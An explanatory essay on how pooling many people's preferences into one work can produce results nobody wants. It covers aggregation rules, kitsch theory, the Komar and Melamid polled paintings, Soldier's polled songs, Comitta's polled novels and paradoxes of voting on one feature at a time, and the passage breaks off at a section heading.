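# How making one work from many people's pooled preferences can produce something nobody wants

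## One work for many tastes: the basic terms and four ways to fail

Pooled preferences are many people's answers, ratings or choices, combined without regard to who gave them. Companies and governments mostly use them to pick one thing from a list, but some people use them to make something new. In the 1990s, the artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid painted pictures to match the results of opinion polls, and AI developers now train models to raise a score based on many people's judgments. The hope is that most people will like a work based on what most people like, and often they do. But the method can also produce a work that none of the people whose preferences were pooled would have picked.

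Suppose a town wants a poster for its railway station and lets the residents decide. The council can ask about features, which are parts of the poster such as its subject, main colour and slogan, and have a designer build a poster from the answers. Or it can commission several finished posters and ask about those. Residents might then give each poster a mark out of ten, rank them all from best to worst, or compare two at a time and say which they prefer (a pairwise choice). The procedure that turns all these answers into one decision is called an aggregation rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a function that assigns a collective decision to each combination of individual answers. This definition is broad enough to include a rule under which one fixed resident decides everything, so we learn little from hearing that the town chose a poster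 unless we also know the rule.

Suppose 21 residents vote on four posters, one each of the carnival, the old bridge, the market and the skyline. The rankings below come from a 21-voter election in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, with posters in place of candidates. The marks out of ten are invented.

| Residents | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Carnival, 10 | Bridge, 9 | Market, 8 | Skyline, 7 |
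| 5 | Carnival, 10 | Market, 9 | Bridge, 8 | Skyline, 7 |
| 7 | Bridge, 9 | Skyline, 8 | Market, 7 | Carnival, 1 |
| 6 | Market, 9 | Bridge, 8 | Skyline, 7 | Carnival, 1 |

If each resident names one favourite, Carnival wins with eight votes, although the other thirteen residents all put it last. If the posters are compared two at a time, Market wins, beating Carnival 13–8, Bridge 11–10 and Skyline 14–7. The Borda count, a rule from 18th-century France, gives a poster one point for every poster that a voter places below it. Bridge wins under that rule, with 44 points to Market's 38. The same ballots therefore produce three different winners under three reasonable rules. Supporters of pairwise comparison and supporters of the Borda count have disagreed since the 1700s.

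Marks contain more information than rankings. You can work out a resident's ranking from their marks, but not the reverse, because a poster ranked last might be dreadful or only slightly duller than the rest. However, adding up marks makes sense only if a one-point gain is equally large for every resident, and a generous marker's seven may be a harsh marker's five. Even with marks, people still have to choose a rule for combining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case with five voters and three candidates in which one candidate has the highest mean grade, another has the highest median but the lowest mean, and the third wins every head-to-head contest.

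### What "nobody wants it" can mean

People use the phrase in at least four senses, and some are much stronger than others.

A poster is unanimously worse, or Pareto-dominated in economists' terms, if every resident ranks it below the same available alternative. Skyline is unanimously worse because all 21 residents prefer Bridge. This is a nearly decisive objection to it. The weak Pareto principle, a standard condition on aggregation rules, requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows an exception for "spurious unanimity", as when two men both want a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. That exception hardly applies to a poster, since everyone can look at it before voting.

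Calling a poster nobody's first choice is a weaker complaint than calling it unanimously worse than another. Every unanimously worse poster is nobody's first choice, but the reverse does not hold. In another five-voter case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two voters rank the options A, D, B, C; two rank them B, D, A, C; and one ranks them C, A, B, D. D is nobody's first choice, but four of the five voters rank it second and no other option beats it on every ballot. It also wins if each voter names two acceptable options, so it could be a reasonable compromise for a divided town.

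Both of these complaints depend on what else is on the shortlist, so it matters who drew it up. Without Bridge on the town's list, the seven residents who ranked it first would have Skyline on top. Skyline would go from being nobody's first choice to being the favourite of a third of the voters, without any change to the poster.

A poster can also fall below everyone's threshold for choosing it, and that threshold depends on how the poster will be used. A resident with one free wall at home might hang nothing below a nine. By that standard, eleven residents would hang Market, ten Bridge, eight Carnival and none Skyline. For a bus shelter a six might be enough, and then all 21 residents would accept Skyline. Rankings contain no information about these thresholds. If every mark in the table were halved, each ballot would rank the posters in the same order, so each of the three rules above would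 pick the same winner. But no mark would be higher than five, so no resident would want any of the posters even in a bus shelter. Nobody would choose to put up Bridge, even though it would still be the first choice of seven people and not unanimously worse than any other poster.

The last sense is low average satisfaction. With the original marks, Bridge averages 8.5, Market 8.2, Skyline 7.3 and Carnival 4.4. Carnival has the lowest average even though it has the most first places. Skyline's average is much higher, but every resident prefers Bridge, so the council could replace Skyline with Bridge and everyone would gain. Replacing Carnival with anything else, however, would take away eight people's favourite.

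### Four failures and where they come from

An incoherent work has parts that do not belong together. This usually happens when a maker combines the winning answers to separate questions about features. Suppose most residents want a poster of a night scene, and most want pale yellow as the main colour. A designer who follows both majorities produces a washed-out night that neither majority had in mind. The residents answered honestly and the council counted correctly, but the council never asked anyone about the whole poster. An incoherent work can therefore easily be unanimously worse than something else the designer could have made.

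A compromise between groups may be coherent and still suit no one, because it falls between their tastes. It comes from averaging people's preferences without first checking whether they fall into groups. For example, eleven residents might want a neon poster and ten a Victorian engraving, and the designer settles on something halfway.

How bad this is depends on the shape of people's preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, the median voter's favourite wins or ties every head-to-head vote. In the example, the median resident is one of the eleven, so majority voting gives the town neon, while blending the styles gives it the halfway poster.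 If preferences are single-peaked, that poster is at least everyone's second choice, since each side prefers it to the other side's style. But if people would rather have either style done properly than a mixture of the two, the halfway poster is everyone's last choice.

Blandness is a milder failure. Skyline, with its scores of seven and eight, is a bland poster. No resident objects to it, but none would hang it on their wall. Works like this tend to come from averaging many examples into a typical one, or from voting under a rule that rewards a lack of objections, such as counting how many people find each poster acceptable. Unlike a failed compromise, a bland work has no camp that dislikes it, and its average score can be quite high. Whether it has failed depends on what it is for. A poster that everyone finds pleasant enough may be exactly right for a bus shelter.

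The remaining failure is a high score without liking, which happens when a maker stops consulting people and relies on a score that stands in for their judgment. Suppose the council has residents quickly rate small pictures on a phone, fits a formula that predicts those ratings, and has the designer try hundreds of versions until one scores 9.8. If residents tended to rate bright pictures higher, the winning version may be painfully bright at full size. Fitting the formula introduced the error, and optimizing against it favored versions where the error was large. AI developers run the same risk with a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to give any output a single score. As in the other three cases, the council could discover the problem by asking residents what they think of the finished poster and reading the answers properly, but here the high score gives it very little reason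 to ask.

### Kitsch

Critics use the word "kitsch" for popular pictures they despise, but kitsch fits badly on the list of failures because plenty of people want it. According to a history that *Kitsch and Perception* (Ortlieb and Carbon, 2018) draws on, the word spread among painters and dealers in Munich between 1860 and 1880 as a name for cheap artistic goods.

The American critic Clement Greenberg made the most famous attack on kitsch in *Avant-Garde and Kitsch* (1939), where he asked how one civilization could produce both a painting by Braque and a cover of the *Saturday Evening Post*. He described kitsch as a cultural "rear-guard" that lives off accumulated experience while the avant-garde moves ahead, and traced its rise to industrialization and universal literacy. Sakai (2026), in *Clement Greenberg and the Politics of the Avant-Garde in His Early Writings*, places the essay within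 the magazine *Partisan Review*'s campaign against Stalinist cultural politics and the Popular Front, the communist-backed alliance against fascism. Greenberg's definition of kitsch has not held up well. According to a headnote to a later copy of the essay, he came to think it ill thought out, and to see middlebrow taste as the real threat to high art.

In *Kitsch and Art*, the philosopher Tomas Kulka (1996) gives a more precise account. He imagines a competent painter who needs to produce a commercially successful piece of kitsch and asks for instructions. First, the subject must carry stock emotions that trigger an unreflective response, so the painter should choose a kitten or a child in tears rather than a chair or a washing machine. Second, viewers must recognize the subject instantly and effortlessly. Third, the picture must not "substantially enrich our associations relating to the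 depicted objects or themes". Kulka holds that each condition is necessary, that the three together are sufficient, and that pictures can meet them to varying degrees.

Ortlieb and Carbon adjust this in two ways. They restrict the emotions to positive ones, and they turn the conditions into a product:

kitschiness = positive emotional charge × identifiability × conventionality

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Because the factors are multiplied, one very low value keeps the score low. Henry Moore's sculptures of a mother and child have a very warm subject, but they score low because viewers struggle to make out what they show. The formula is a proposal for future experiments and does not come from data.

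These definitions separate kitsch from blandness. In a 2011 essay, *Kitch and Art*, Kulka argues that kitsch is a category of its own, with no gradual transition to bad or mediocre art. Skyline is bland because it moves nobody, whereas half the town might well give a nine to a kitsch poster of a kitten on the old bridge.

People might also rate kitsch lower than their feelings warrant. Ortlieb and Carbon report an earlier experiment on decorative household objects in which kitschy ones scored better on an implicit association test, which infers attitudes indirectly, than on ordinary rating scales. They call the evidence preliminary. If it holds, some people like kitsch more than they are willing to say, which is roughly the opposite of giving a high score to something they don't like.

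That reluctance points to an old dispute over whether "kitsch" describes a work or looks down on the people who enjoy it. Schmalzried (2024), in *The Antinomy of Kitsch*, reviews two traditional definitions: kitsch as fake art that fools a naive public, and kitsch as work too poor to count as art. Writers who took the first view often identified the naive public with a social class, the working class for Greenberg and the lower middle class for others. Schmalzried objects to the first definition that many people know what they are enjoying, since they speak of guilty pleasures, and to the second that nobody judges a coffee mug or a Christmas bauble as a failed artwork. Schmalzried instead defines kitsch without reference to art, as anything people make or perform whose main function is to let a large group enjoy their own emotions easily. On this definition, the word becomes an insult when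 someone applies the standards of art to a thing that has a different purpose.

The philosopher Robert Solomon went further in defending kitsch. According to an essay in Confluence, he granted that kitsch manipulates emotions but replied that all expressions of opinion do something similar, and that people complain mainly when the emotions are tender. Ryynänen (2018), in *Contemporary Kitsch*, describes a wider shift in the same direction, from attacks on kitsch between the wars to interest in and acceptance of cute mass-produced objects.

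Schmalzried seems right about the sneer, so if residents choose the kitten poster, its being kitsch is no evidence that the poll went wrong. Kulka's last condition still raises a concern, because a picture that adds nothing to what viewers already know may please them at once and then stop holding their interest. Ortlieb and Carbon expect this mainly among viewers who look to art for something new. The council cannot learn from a poll of first reactions how many such viewers live in the town.

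## Asking people for features: the polled paintings, songs and novels

Asking about features is easy, because a pollster can do it before anyone has made anything. Building a work from the winning answers is feature-by-feature majority, although a winning answer often gets less than half the votes. Komar and Melamid began doing this with paintings in 1993, the composer Dave Soldier joined them to do it with songs in 1996 and 1997, and the novelist Tom Comitta did it with a pair of novels published in 2025. Each project also included work built from the least popular answers. All three projects are partly jokes, and none of the makers was running an experiment on taste. But they published many of their questions and percentages, so readers can trace how an answer became part of a picture and how often the makers had to decide for themselves.

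### The paintings

The idea came from Bayonne, New Jersey, where Komar and Melamid had a studio. Melamid told The Nation (1994) that the town's only picture shop sold landscapes he thought terrible. He could not tell whether people liked them or had nothing else to buy, so the two artists decided to ask. The Nation Institute sponsored a national poll, which Melamid said cost $40,000. The Boston firm Marttila & Kiley carried it out, carefully by the standards of market research. According to Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*, interviewers telephoned 1,001 adults in the 48 contiguous states between 10 and 21 December 1993. The firm drew households at random, including those with unlisted numbers, and a typical interview took 24 minutes.

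The archived tally, *List of USA Survey Results*, includes the answers below. The shares do not add up to 100 because some people chose other answers or none.

| Question | Most popular answer | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor or indoor scene | Outdoor, 88% | Indoor, 5% |
| Simple or busy | Simple, 71% | Busy, 17% |
| Clothing of figures | Fully clothed, 68% | Partially clothed, 13% |
| Curves or angles | Soft curves, 66% | Sharp angles, 22% |
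| Traditional or modern | Traditional, 64% | Modern, 25% |
| Realistic or "different-looking" | Realistic, 60% | Different, 30% |
| Wild or domestic animals | Wild, 51% | Domestic, 27% |
| Kind of outdoor scene | Lakes, rivers and oceans, 49% | Forests, 19% |
| Mood | Festive, 49% | Serious, 37% |
| One person or a group | Group, 48% | One person, 34% |
| Favourite colour | Blue, 44% | Green, 12% |
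| Larger or smaller | Larger, 41% | Smaller, 34% |
| Season | Autumn, 33% | Spring, 26% |

Nearly everyone wanted an outdoor scene, but only a third chose autumn, and even blue was the choice of less than half. The painting's size appears to reflect the choice of even fewer people. *This is Not a Book*, ARTMargins' review of the artists' book about the project, *Painting by Numbers*, reports that 67% of the sample wanted a picture the size of a dishwasher. That seems to be 67% of only the 41% who had already said they liked larger paintings. If so, about 27% of the sample chose dishwasher size, compared with about 23% who liked smaller paintings and chose the size of a 19-inch television.

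Ross (1995), in *Poll Stars*, describes the resulting painting, *America's Most Wanted*, as a tranquil lake landscape with people relaxing in the foreground and a heroic George Washington. It also has autumn trees and deer. Comitta, in *What Do Americans Really Want to Read?*, describes *America's Most Unwanted* as a paperback-sized canvas of thickly painted triangles in beige, yellow and orange.

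The water, the blue and the clothed people in the landscape follow directly from the answers, but Washington does not. Half the sample said it made no difference whether the people in a painting were famous. Among those who liked paintings of famous figures, 56% preferred figures from long ago. The interviewers gave Lincoln and Jesus as examples. For wild animals they suggested lions, giraffes or deer, and the artists chose deer. A picture with a president, some tourists and wildlife also seems to conflict with the wishes of the 71% who wanted a painting to be as simple as possible.

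No poll question covered how to arrange these features. According to ARTMargins, the artists used a template for the composition, an ideal landscape based on the 17th-century Italian painter Domenichino. The Nation asked Melamid whether the same poll could have led to other pictures. He said he did not know, and talked instead about how hard the job had been, saying he and Komar had repainted their small blue landscape "hundreds of times". A visitor to the project's website asked whether the yawning hippopotamus head he thought he saw in the lake was really there. The artists replied that he was both seeing and projecting.

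They had also planned to paint different pictures for different income groups, but dropped the plan because the same answers kept winning. Melamid said that blue lost support as income and education rose but still came first in every group. The Irish Times' *all in the best possible taste* found that support for blue was strongest among conservative white men in their forties who lived in the central states and never went to museums.

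Komar and Melamid went on to commission polls elsewhere. The University at Albany's *The People's Choice* lists a pair of paintings for each of fourteen countries, including Iceland, Portugal, Kenya and China, plus a pair for the web. Most of the wanted paintings look alike. The Russian one is another lake scene, with Jesus in place of Washington. When website visitors asked why the paintings were so similar, the artists said the poll answers had been similar too, with blue and outdoor scenes most popular everywhere.

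The answers are better evidence of a shared taste than the paintings, because the same two men painted every picture from a template. In China, for example, researchers interviewed 2,462 people face to face in the early summer of 1995, using a questionnaire from the artists' studio, according to *China's Most Wanted*. Respondents liked outdoor scenes and blue, as elsewhere. But they split evenly on which outdoor scene they preferred, on shades of colour and on whether brushstrokes should show, and most would not commit to a size. Unlike the Americans, they also thought paintings should serve some higher goal. The artists still painted another landscape, with an ox in it and a portrait of Mao hanging from a tree.

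The Dutch painting is the one exception, due as much to the artists as to the Dutch. Moroney, in *Holland's most wanted...; and unwanted*, reports that 43% of 949 Dutch adults voted for pure abstraction, an unusually high share but still a minority. Moroney writes that the artists "took licence" from this, perhaps for the sake of variety, and announced that the Dutch alone prefer abstract art. They then followed the other answers closely, measuring out the pigments in proportion to the votes for each colour (31% blue, 18% green, 13% red, 11% yellow). The result is a small, smooth abstract, 27 by 34 centimetres, in a frame of electric-blue gloss paint. A painter who started from a different answer in the same poll would have made something very different, because the illustrator Rien Poortvliet, famous for a book about gnomes, came level with Van Gogh at 87% as one of the best-known and most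 appreciated artists in the country.

### The songs

Soldier wrote the music poll himself and ran it in spring 1996 on the website of the Dia Center for the Arts, the New York institution that also hosted the paintings online. About 500 visitors took part. Because they had chosen to visit an art foundation's website, they were less representative of the public than a random telephone sample. Dia Center for the Arts' *The Web's Most Wanted* likewise warns that the 3,001 respondents to its online painting poll were not representative. In *Web Survey Results*, the share for blue is 27%, compared with 44% in the telephone poll.

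*The People's Choice Music*, by Komar, Melamid and Soldier, describes the two songs that came from the poll answers. The most wanted song lasts about five minutes and tells a love story. A band of three to ten players accompanies low male and female voices in a rock and R&B style, with guitar, piano, saxophone, bass, drums, violin, cello and synthesizer. Respondents wanted moderation in most things, including tempo and pitch range. The most unwanted song runs for more than 25 minutes and switches abruptly between loud and quiet, fast and slow. An operatic soprano raps, and a children's choir sings jingles and holiday songs. The synthesizer appears in both songs. The accordion and the bagpipe tied as the most unwanted instrument, with only 13% each.

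Soldier predicts in his notes that the wanted song will please 72% of listeners, plus or minus 12, and that fewer than 200 people in the world will enjoy the unwanted one. The first figure is based on the assumption that people's liking for each factor follows a bell curve. The second depends on dislikes being unrelated, so that someone who hates bagpipes is no more likely than anyone else to hate elevator music. Neither number measures how people responded to the songs. Soldier seems well aware of what the arithmetic leaves out, since he promises that the wanted song will succeed even "to the point of sensory overload and stylistic discohesion".

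The poll gave him a line-up, a length and a subject. It gave him no tune, and Nina Mankin had to write the words.

### The novels

Comitta drafted the questions by remixing the earlier art and music polls, and Katherine Cornwall, a survey-design specialist at Johns Hopkins University, turned the draft into a 76-question survey. It ran for two days in December 2021, and 1,045 people across the United States answered it. Comitta then sorted the results into two "recipes", parts of which appear here.

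| Question | Wanted novel | Unwanted novel |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | Past, 67% | Present, 33% |
| Form | Traditional, 62% | Experimental, 38% |
| Ending | Resolved, 57% | Unresolved, 41% |
| Point of view | Third person, 56% | Second person, 2% |
| Main character's morals | Good, 54% | Bad, 46% |
| Descriptions | Long, 54% | Short, 46% |
| Length | 200–300 pages, 36% | Over 500 pages, 8% |
| Setting | Large cities, 31% | Rural area, 9% |

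The features counted as "unwanted" varied widely in popularity. Hardly anyone asked for a novel in the second person, but 46% of respondents preferred a main character with bad morals. Bad morals went into the Unwanted novel because slightly more people preferred good ones. Meanwhile, thriller or mystery became the most wanted genre with only 20%, mostly because the genre question offered many answers and the morals question offered two. In a passage of the Unwanted novel that appeared in The Brooklyn Rail (2025), Comitta's narrator suggests that *The Least Wanted Novel* might have been a more accurate title.

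A similar problem lies behind what Comitta calls a glaring contradiction. Falling in or out of love was the most wanted activity for characters, but romance was the most unwanted genre. Since 19% chose love and 37% chose romance, the two results could have come from different readers, with nobody contradicting themselves. Comitta suggests that people look down on romance because they see it as women's literature, which may be right but isn't needed to explain the percentages.

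To turn the percentages into a plot, Comitta looked for answers that would fit together. After love, the most popular activities were crime (particularly murder), being creative (particularly writing) and helping others (particularly as a spiritual leader). The most popular topic was science and technology. Comitta combined these into the story of Alix Finn, a lovesick working-class woman caught up in a criminal conspiracy in Silicon Valley, and made a technology boss called D. J. Wylde the spiritual leader. More than half of the respondents had no preference about the main character's gender, so Comitta went with the 25% who wanted a woman. Comitta says that another author might have assigned these characteristics differently.

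Even 76 poll answers leave much of a novel undecided. For diction and story structure, Comitta took about 100 further data points from *The Bestseller Code* (2016), in which Jodie Archer and Matthew Jockers used a computer program to analyse 500 books from the *New York Times* bestseller lists. That was still not enough, so Comitta read dozens of thrillers and took online courses taught by Dan Brown and James Patterson. Comitta also used a language model that Cambridge Day describes as older than ChatGPT. According to Compact, Comitta estimates that about a quarter of the book came from prompting the model and reworking its output. Complete Review's conclusion that the poll offered "only a sort of guidance" seems fair.

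The Unwanted novel in Comitta's *People's Choice Literature* (2025) is a Christmas story told in letters about elderly aristocratic tennis players on Mars, with talking animals and a hundred pages of horror stories. Some of this must have come from Comitta rather than the poll.

### Questions without pictures

Some of the best objections to the method came from people who had just answered the questions. Komar and Melamid put a version of their poll on the web and published letters about it, along with their replies. Many of the writers had wanted to answer "neither" or "both". One pointed out that a choice between wild and domestic animals takes for granted that there will be animals. The artists replied that the questions were hypothetical: if you had to look at a painting of an animal, which would you prefer? If an overwhelming majority turned out to like abstract art, they added, there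 would be no animals. (In the Netherlands, 43% was enough.)

Other visitors said that the questions made no sense without a picture. One said he might favour hard geometric shapes while looking at a Richard Diebenkorn painting and soft curves while looking at a Paul Klee. Another wrote that she cared about the whole composition and did not pick paintings for having her favourite colour. This objection is harder to meet than the one about animals, because adding a box marked "neither" does not help someone whose answer about curves depends on the rest of the painting. The Dia Center's notes on the American poll report that regular museum-goers and people with more education were more likely to say that their opinion of a picture depended on several things at once. This suggests that such people are fairly common among those who know most about art.

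The artists' usual defence was that they had hired professionals to write the survey and were only using it as a tool, like a brush, so complaints should go to the manufacturers. One visitor answered that in this project the tool was the work, so the artists could hardly disown it. The artists conceded that market research is not objective, "but it is a fact of life". Moroney raises another difficulty, which is that the artists extrapolated from questions about people's tastes at home and then hung the results in big white museums.

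In his interview with The Nation, Melamid had already been harder on the survey than most of these critics. He had hoped for great discoveries, but he found the results unsurprising. He thought this was "the fault of the poll, not the people." The people he met in Bayonne could not say exactly what they wanted either, but watching artists work gave them ideas of what was possible. One young man offered $1,000 for a picture Melamid describes as normal, elite painting with nothing kitschy about it. In the poll, only 17% said they would consider spending $500 or more on a piece they really liked. Melamid thought that perhaps people had to be shown things, and he talked of buying a van and driving round the country making art among them.

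The poll contains better evidence for the passer-by's view than his single offer. The interviewers also asked about well-known artists by name, which is closer to asking about finished pictures. Norman Rockwell did best, with 81% favourable, followed by Rembrandt with 78% and Picasso with 65%. Rockwell painted many crowded scenes of people indoors, and a typical Picasso looks nothing like a photograph. Nobody would have predicted the popularity of either from the majorities for outdoor scenes, simplicity and realism. Fame explains some of it, since about half the sample had never heard of Jackson Pollock. Still, the same 1,001 people seemed to have rather different tastes when asked about artists than when asked about features.

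Ross has a broader objection to polling. He thinks people's answers to carefully prepared questions reveal almost nothing about the opinions they might find they shared if they had a real chance to work them out together. That is hard to test, but Komar and Melamid did talk with some people in person. They sat in on focus groups, and The Attic's *ART BY POPULAR DEMAND* describes town meetings in Ithaca, New York, where people told them about the pictures they imagined. Melamid said the focus groups may have been his favorite part of the project because they were face to face. The people there seemed to him passionate but short of words.

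### What people wanted for themselves

People answered differently when pollsters asked what picture they would commission if money were no object. The largest number chose portraits of themselves, their children and so on, as The Nation's interviewers pointed out to Melamid. He called this a wish for "private relevance" and said that art would feel closer to people if they could see their girlfriend or their dog in a painting.

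A shared painting cannot satisfy people who each want a portrait of their own children. A thousand such people might all answer "family portrait" in a poll, but each would want a different picture. If the pollster counts their answers as votes for the same thing, the resulting painting will show nearly all of them somebody else's family.

Nearly thirty years later, Comitta asked almost the same question: if you had unlimited resources and could commission your favourite author to write a novel just for you, what would it be about? Most people named a genre, such as a science-fiction thriller, but some gave answers no pollster would have thought to offer. One wanted Jay-Z to write their biography. Others asked for a history of Frank Sinatra, a mystery set in the Rome of Marcus Aurelius, and a story in which cats take over the world and get rid of the government.

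Comitta used many of these wishes in the Unwanted novel. Each came from only one person, or 0.1% of the sample, so by the project's rules it was about as unwanted as anything could be. Oddly, the book of things people did not want therefore included things people had asked for in their own words.

This is easy to overstate. Most of Comitta's respondents stuck to familiar genres even when they could have had anything, and asking for a book "just for you" invites an eccentric reply. The painting project's focus groups also produced a mix of conventional and eccentric requests. ARTMargins quotes one participant who wanted to see "a dying Republican" and another who wanted something they had never seen and could not imagine. The Attic quotes a request for a realistic picture of an old hillside farm, from someone who might have been quite happy with a blue landscape.

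### Does nobody want them?

The philosopher Arthur Danto asked, in the title of his essay for *Painting by Numbers*, whether a painting can be the most wanted even if nobody wants it. According to ARTMargins, what a poll identifies as most wanted is "precisely what nobody wants", except for whoever ordered the poll. Other critics mostly agree. Ross calls the American and Russian results "wretched art", and Moroney found the Dutch abstract "consummately vapid". Komar himself hoped the wanted paintings would horrify people enough to change their tastes.

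These are the opinions of one artist and a few professional critics, whose tastes the project set out to bypass. They may be right about the paintings, but their opinions are poor evidence of what the 1,001 people polled by telephone would think. Reports of other people's reactions are few and mixed. Ross writes that when Russian television asked public figures about the Russian painting, a regional army commander approved and a nationalist leader did not. Some visitors to the website admired how the artists had combined each country's wishes, but one called the wanted paintings the height of bad taste.

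Another visitor suggested showing people *America's Most Wanted* next to a Picasso, a Rembrandt and a Matisse, and asking which they like best. If most of them chose one of the others, the poll's questions might have missed what people feel about art, or people might not know what they like. Nobody appears to have published such a study for any of the three projects, and there seem to be no ratings of the finished works from a sample of the public or from the people polled. The claim that nobody wants these works is therefore untested, and so is Soldier's claim that 72% of listeners will like his song.

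The available evidence is more about attention than liking. Yow (2008) found the two songs circulating online more than ten years after they came out, and Far Out's *‘The Most Unwanted Song’* states, without giving figures, that the unwanted one became the more popular. If that is true, it counts against the prediction that fewer than 200 people would enjoy it. But people may well share the song because they find children singing about shopping at Walmart funny, and never want to hear all of it again.

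Reviews of the novels are split. Kirkus Reviews (2025) found the Wanted novel deliberately clichéd but still full of momentum, and thought the book as a whole sometimes felt like "an ornate prank". Compact's reviewer thought a computer could easily have written the whole thing. In an endorsement for the publisher, the novelist Jonathan Lethem called the Unwanted novel the more entertaining and valuable of the two.

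Lethem was not the only one to prefer the unwanted work. Moroney found the Dutch unwanted painting, a huge interior with a cat, Bill Clinton and a view of New York, "curiously arresting" in person. A visitor to the website liked France's least wanted painting best. All of these people had sought out experimental art or had a professional reason to look at it, so their preference for the stranger work is not very surprising. Someone who buys only two thrillers a year might choose differently.

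### What already sells

It is also possible that the polls worked and found what shops already sell. Soldier says his survey confirms that popular songs already give an accurate estimate of what the public wants. Melamid noticed that Americans could buy landscapes anywhere, though not good ones. In Moscow, Ross found street sellers offering nearly every modern style, but landscapes like the Russian *Most Wanted* outnumbered the rest.

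Comitta makes the most detailed case. The poll results match much of what Archer and Jockers found in bestsellers, including third-person narration, working-class characters, big cities and few talking animals. Archer and Jockers's program also selected Dave Eggers's *The Circle* as the ideal bestseller. Comitta points out that the Wanted novel closely resembles it, since both are thrillers about a working-class woman struggling against an advanced technology, with a murder and a love story. This resemblance is weak evidence because Comitta used *The Bestseller Code* to help write the Wanted novel. The match with the poll answers is stronger evidence because respondents gave those answers before Comitta wrote the book.

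None of this answers Melamid's original question in Bayonne, whether people liked the pictures in the shop or had never seen any others. He suspected that people knew little about art and told the pollsters what they knew. Comitta has the same doubt about the wanted song, which may reflect something innate or just what was on the radio in 1996. Someone who has seen every kind of painting and loves landscapes gives the same answer as someone who has only seen landscapes for sale.

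Either way, the match with the market suggests that people's answers about features had some basis, since many people do buy pictures of lakes. But this only partly defends *America's Most Wanted*, because the most specific complaint is about how its parts fit together. ARTMargins observes that Washington and the holidaymakers don't look at one another, as if they were on different planes, and compares the painting to a breakfast cereal with an extra helping of everything and no connection between the ingredients. A painter selling landscapes on a Moscow street, by contrast, could leave out anything that spoiled the view.

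## Combining the winning features into one work

Even with only three voters and three features, a designer can follow every majority and still produce the poster that all the voters like least. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are deciding whether the station poster should show the carnival, the bridge and the market. They vote on each subject separately, and the designer includes whatever gets a majority. All three like every subject, but they think a poster with more than two would be a mess.

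| | Carnival | Bridge | Market | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | Carnival and market |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Carnival and bridge |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | Carnival and market |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | |

Each subject wins its vote, so the designer puts all three on the poster. All three members would have preferred any of the seven alternatives, which are the three posters with two subjects, the three with one, and the one with just the town's name. The rankings come from *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter in which three roommates vote on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet, while each secretly believes they cannot afford all three. More voters would not help. If a thousand people shared each member's tastes, every subject would win 2,000–1,000, and all 3,000 people would still rank the poster with all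 three subjects last.

### When one feature depends on another

Ana wants the bridge on the poster unless the carnival and the market are both already there. Her ballot lets her vote for the bridge but not add that condition.

People have separable preferences if what they want for any feature, or any group of features, never depends on the rest. Checking one feature at a time can miss some of the dependence. The textbook describes someone making a dessert from chocolate syrup, milk and ice cream, who would always rather include each ingredient than leave it out, whatever else is in the dessert. If they could add only syrup or only milk to ice cream, they would choose syrup, but without ice cream they would choose milk, because it is easier to drink on its own.

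If someone's preferences are separable, their last choice is always the exact opposite of their favourite. Ana's last choice would then be the market alone. The crowded poster gives her two of the three things she asked for, so she could not rank it lower than fifth out of eight. Similar reasoning works for any number of voters and yes-or-no features. A person with separable preferences can rank the winning combination last only if they lost every vote, and fewer than half of the voters lose any given vote. So most voters can rank the result last only if some of them have preferences that are not separable.

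But everyone can prefer the same alternative to the winning result even when their preferences are separable. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) point out in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* that three people who cast these same ballots might all prefer three noes to three yeses. Suppose Ana gains a point for the carnival and a point for the bridge, but loses three if the market appears. Ben loses three for the bridge, Cleo loses three for the carnival, and each gains a point for either of the other subjects. They start with a poster showing only the town's name and vote on one subject at a time. Ana and Ben vote to add the carnival, Ana and Cleo the bridge, and Ben and Cleo the market. Each addition wins 2–1 because the ballots record only whether each person wants a subject, not how much they would mind losing the vote. By the end, each member has gained two points and lost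 three, so all of them would prefer the bare poster.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver prove that voting question by question rules out such results only if the winning combination is always somebody's favourite. With three or more questions, or an even number of voters, no rule that treats all voters alike and decides every question in the same way can ensure this. Majority voting can ensure it when there are two questions and an odd number of voters.

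Choosing each feature by majority works well when people give every feature equal weight and judge a work by how many of their choices it matches. The result then has the largest possible total number of matches, so no other work can be better for everyone. The crowded poster matches six of the committee's nine answers, and no other poster matches more. The method therefore suits jobs where the features matter about equally and do not affect one another.

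It is hard to say how often that is true of people's tastes. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, count the possible rankings in which the preferred answer to each question never depends on the others. For two yes-or-no questions, 8 of 24 rankings qualify. For three, 384 of 40,320 do, less than 1%. Real people do not pick their rankings at random, so these shares don't measure how common such preferences are. Still, examples of dependence are easy to find. A voter might want longer prison sentences only if the state also builds more prisons, or support either of two bond issues but not both, out of concern for the state's credit rating. Visitors to Komar and Melamid's website had the same difficulty answering one question in isolation when the poll asked them about curves without showing them a painting.

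*A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that when some preferences are not separable, majority voting on each issue may miss a combination that would beat every other one head to head. It may instead select one that loses to every other, or one that every voter ranks last. The paper also gives an example from a vote held on the internet.

*Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, by Xia, Lang and Ying, shows that two features are enough for a very bad result. In its example, five people vote on a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two want only the pool, two want only the court, and for all four, having both is the last choice. The fifth person wants both. If everyone votes for the parts of their favourite combination, the pool and the court each win 3–2, and four of the five people get their last choice. Xia and colleagues note that this assumption about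 how people vote is questionable. Someone who wants a pool only if there is no court has no obvious way to answer a question about the pool alone.

### Winning combinations on real ballots

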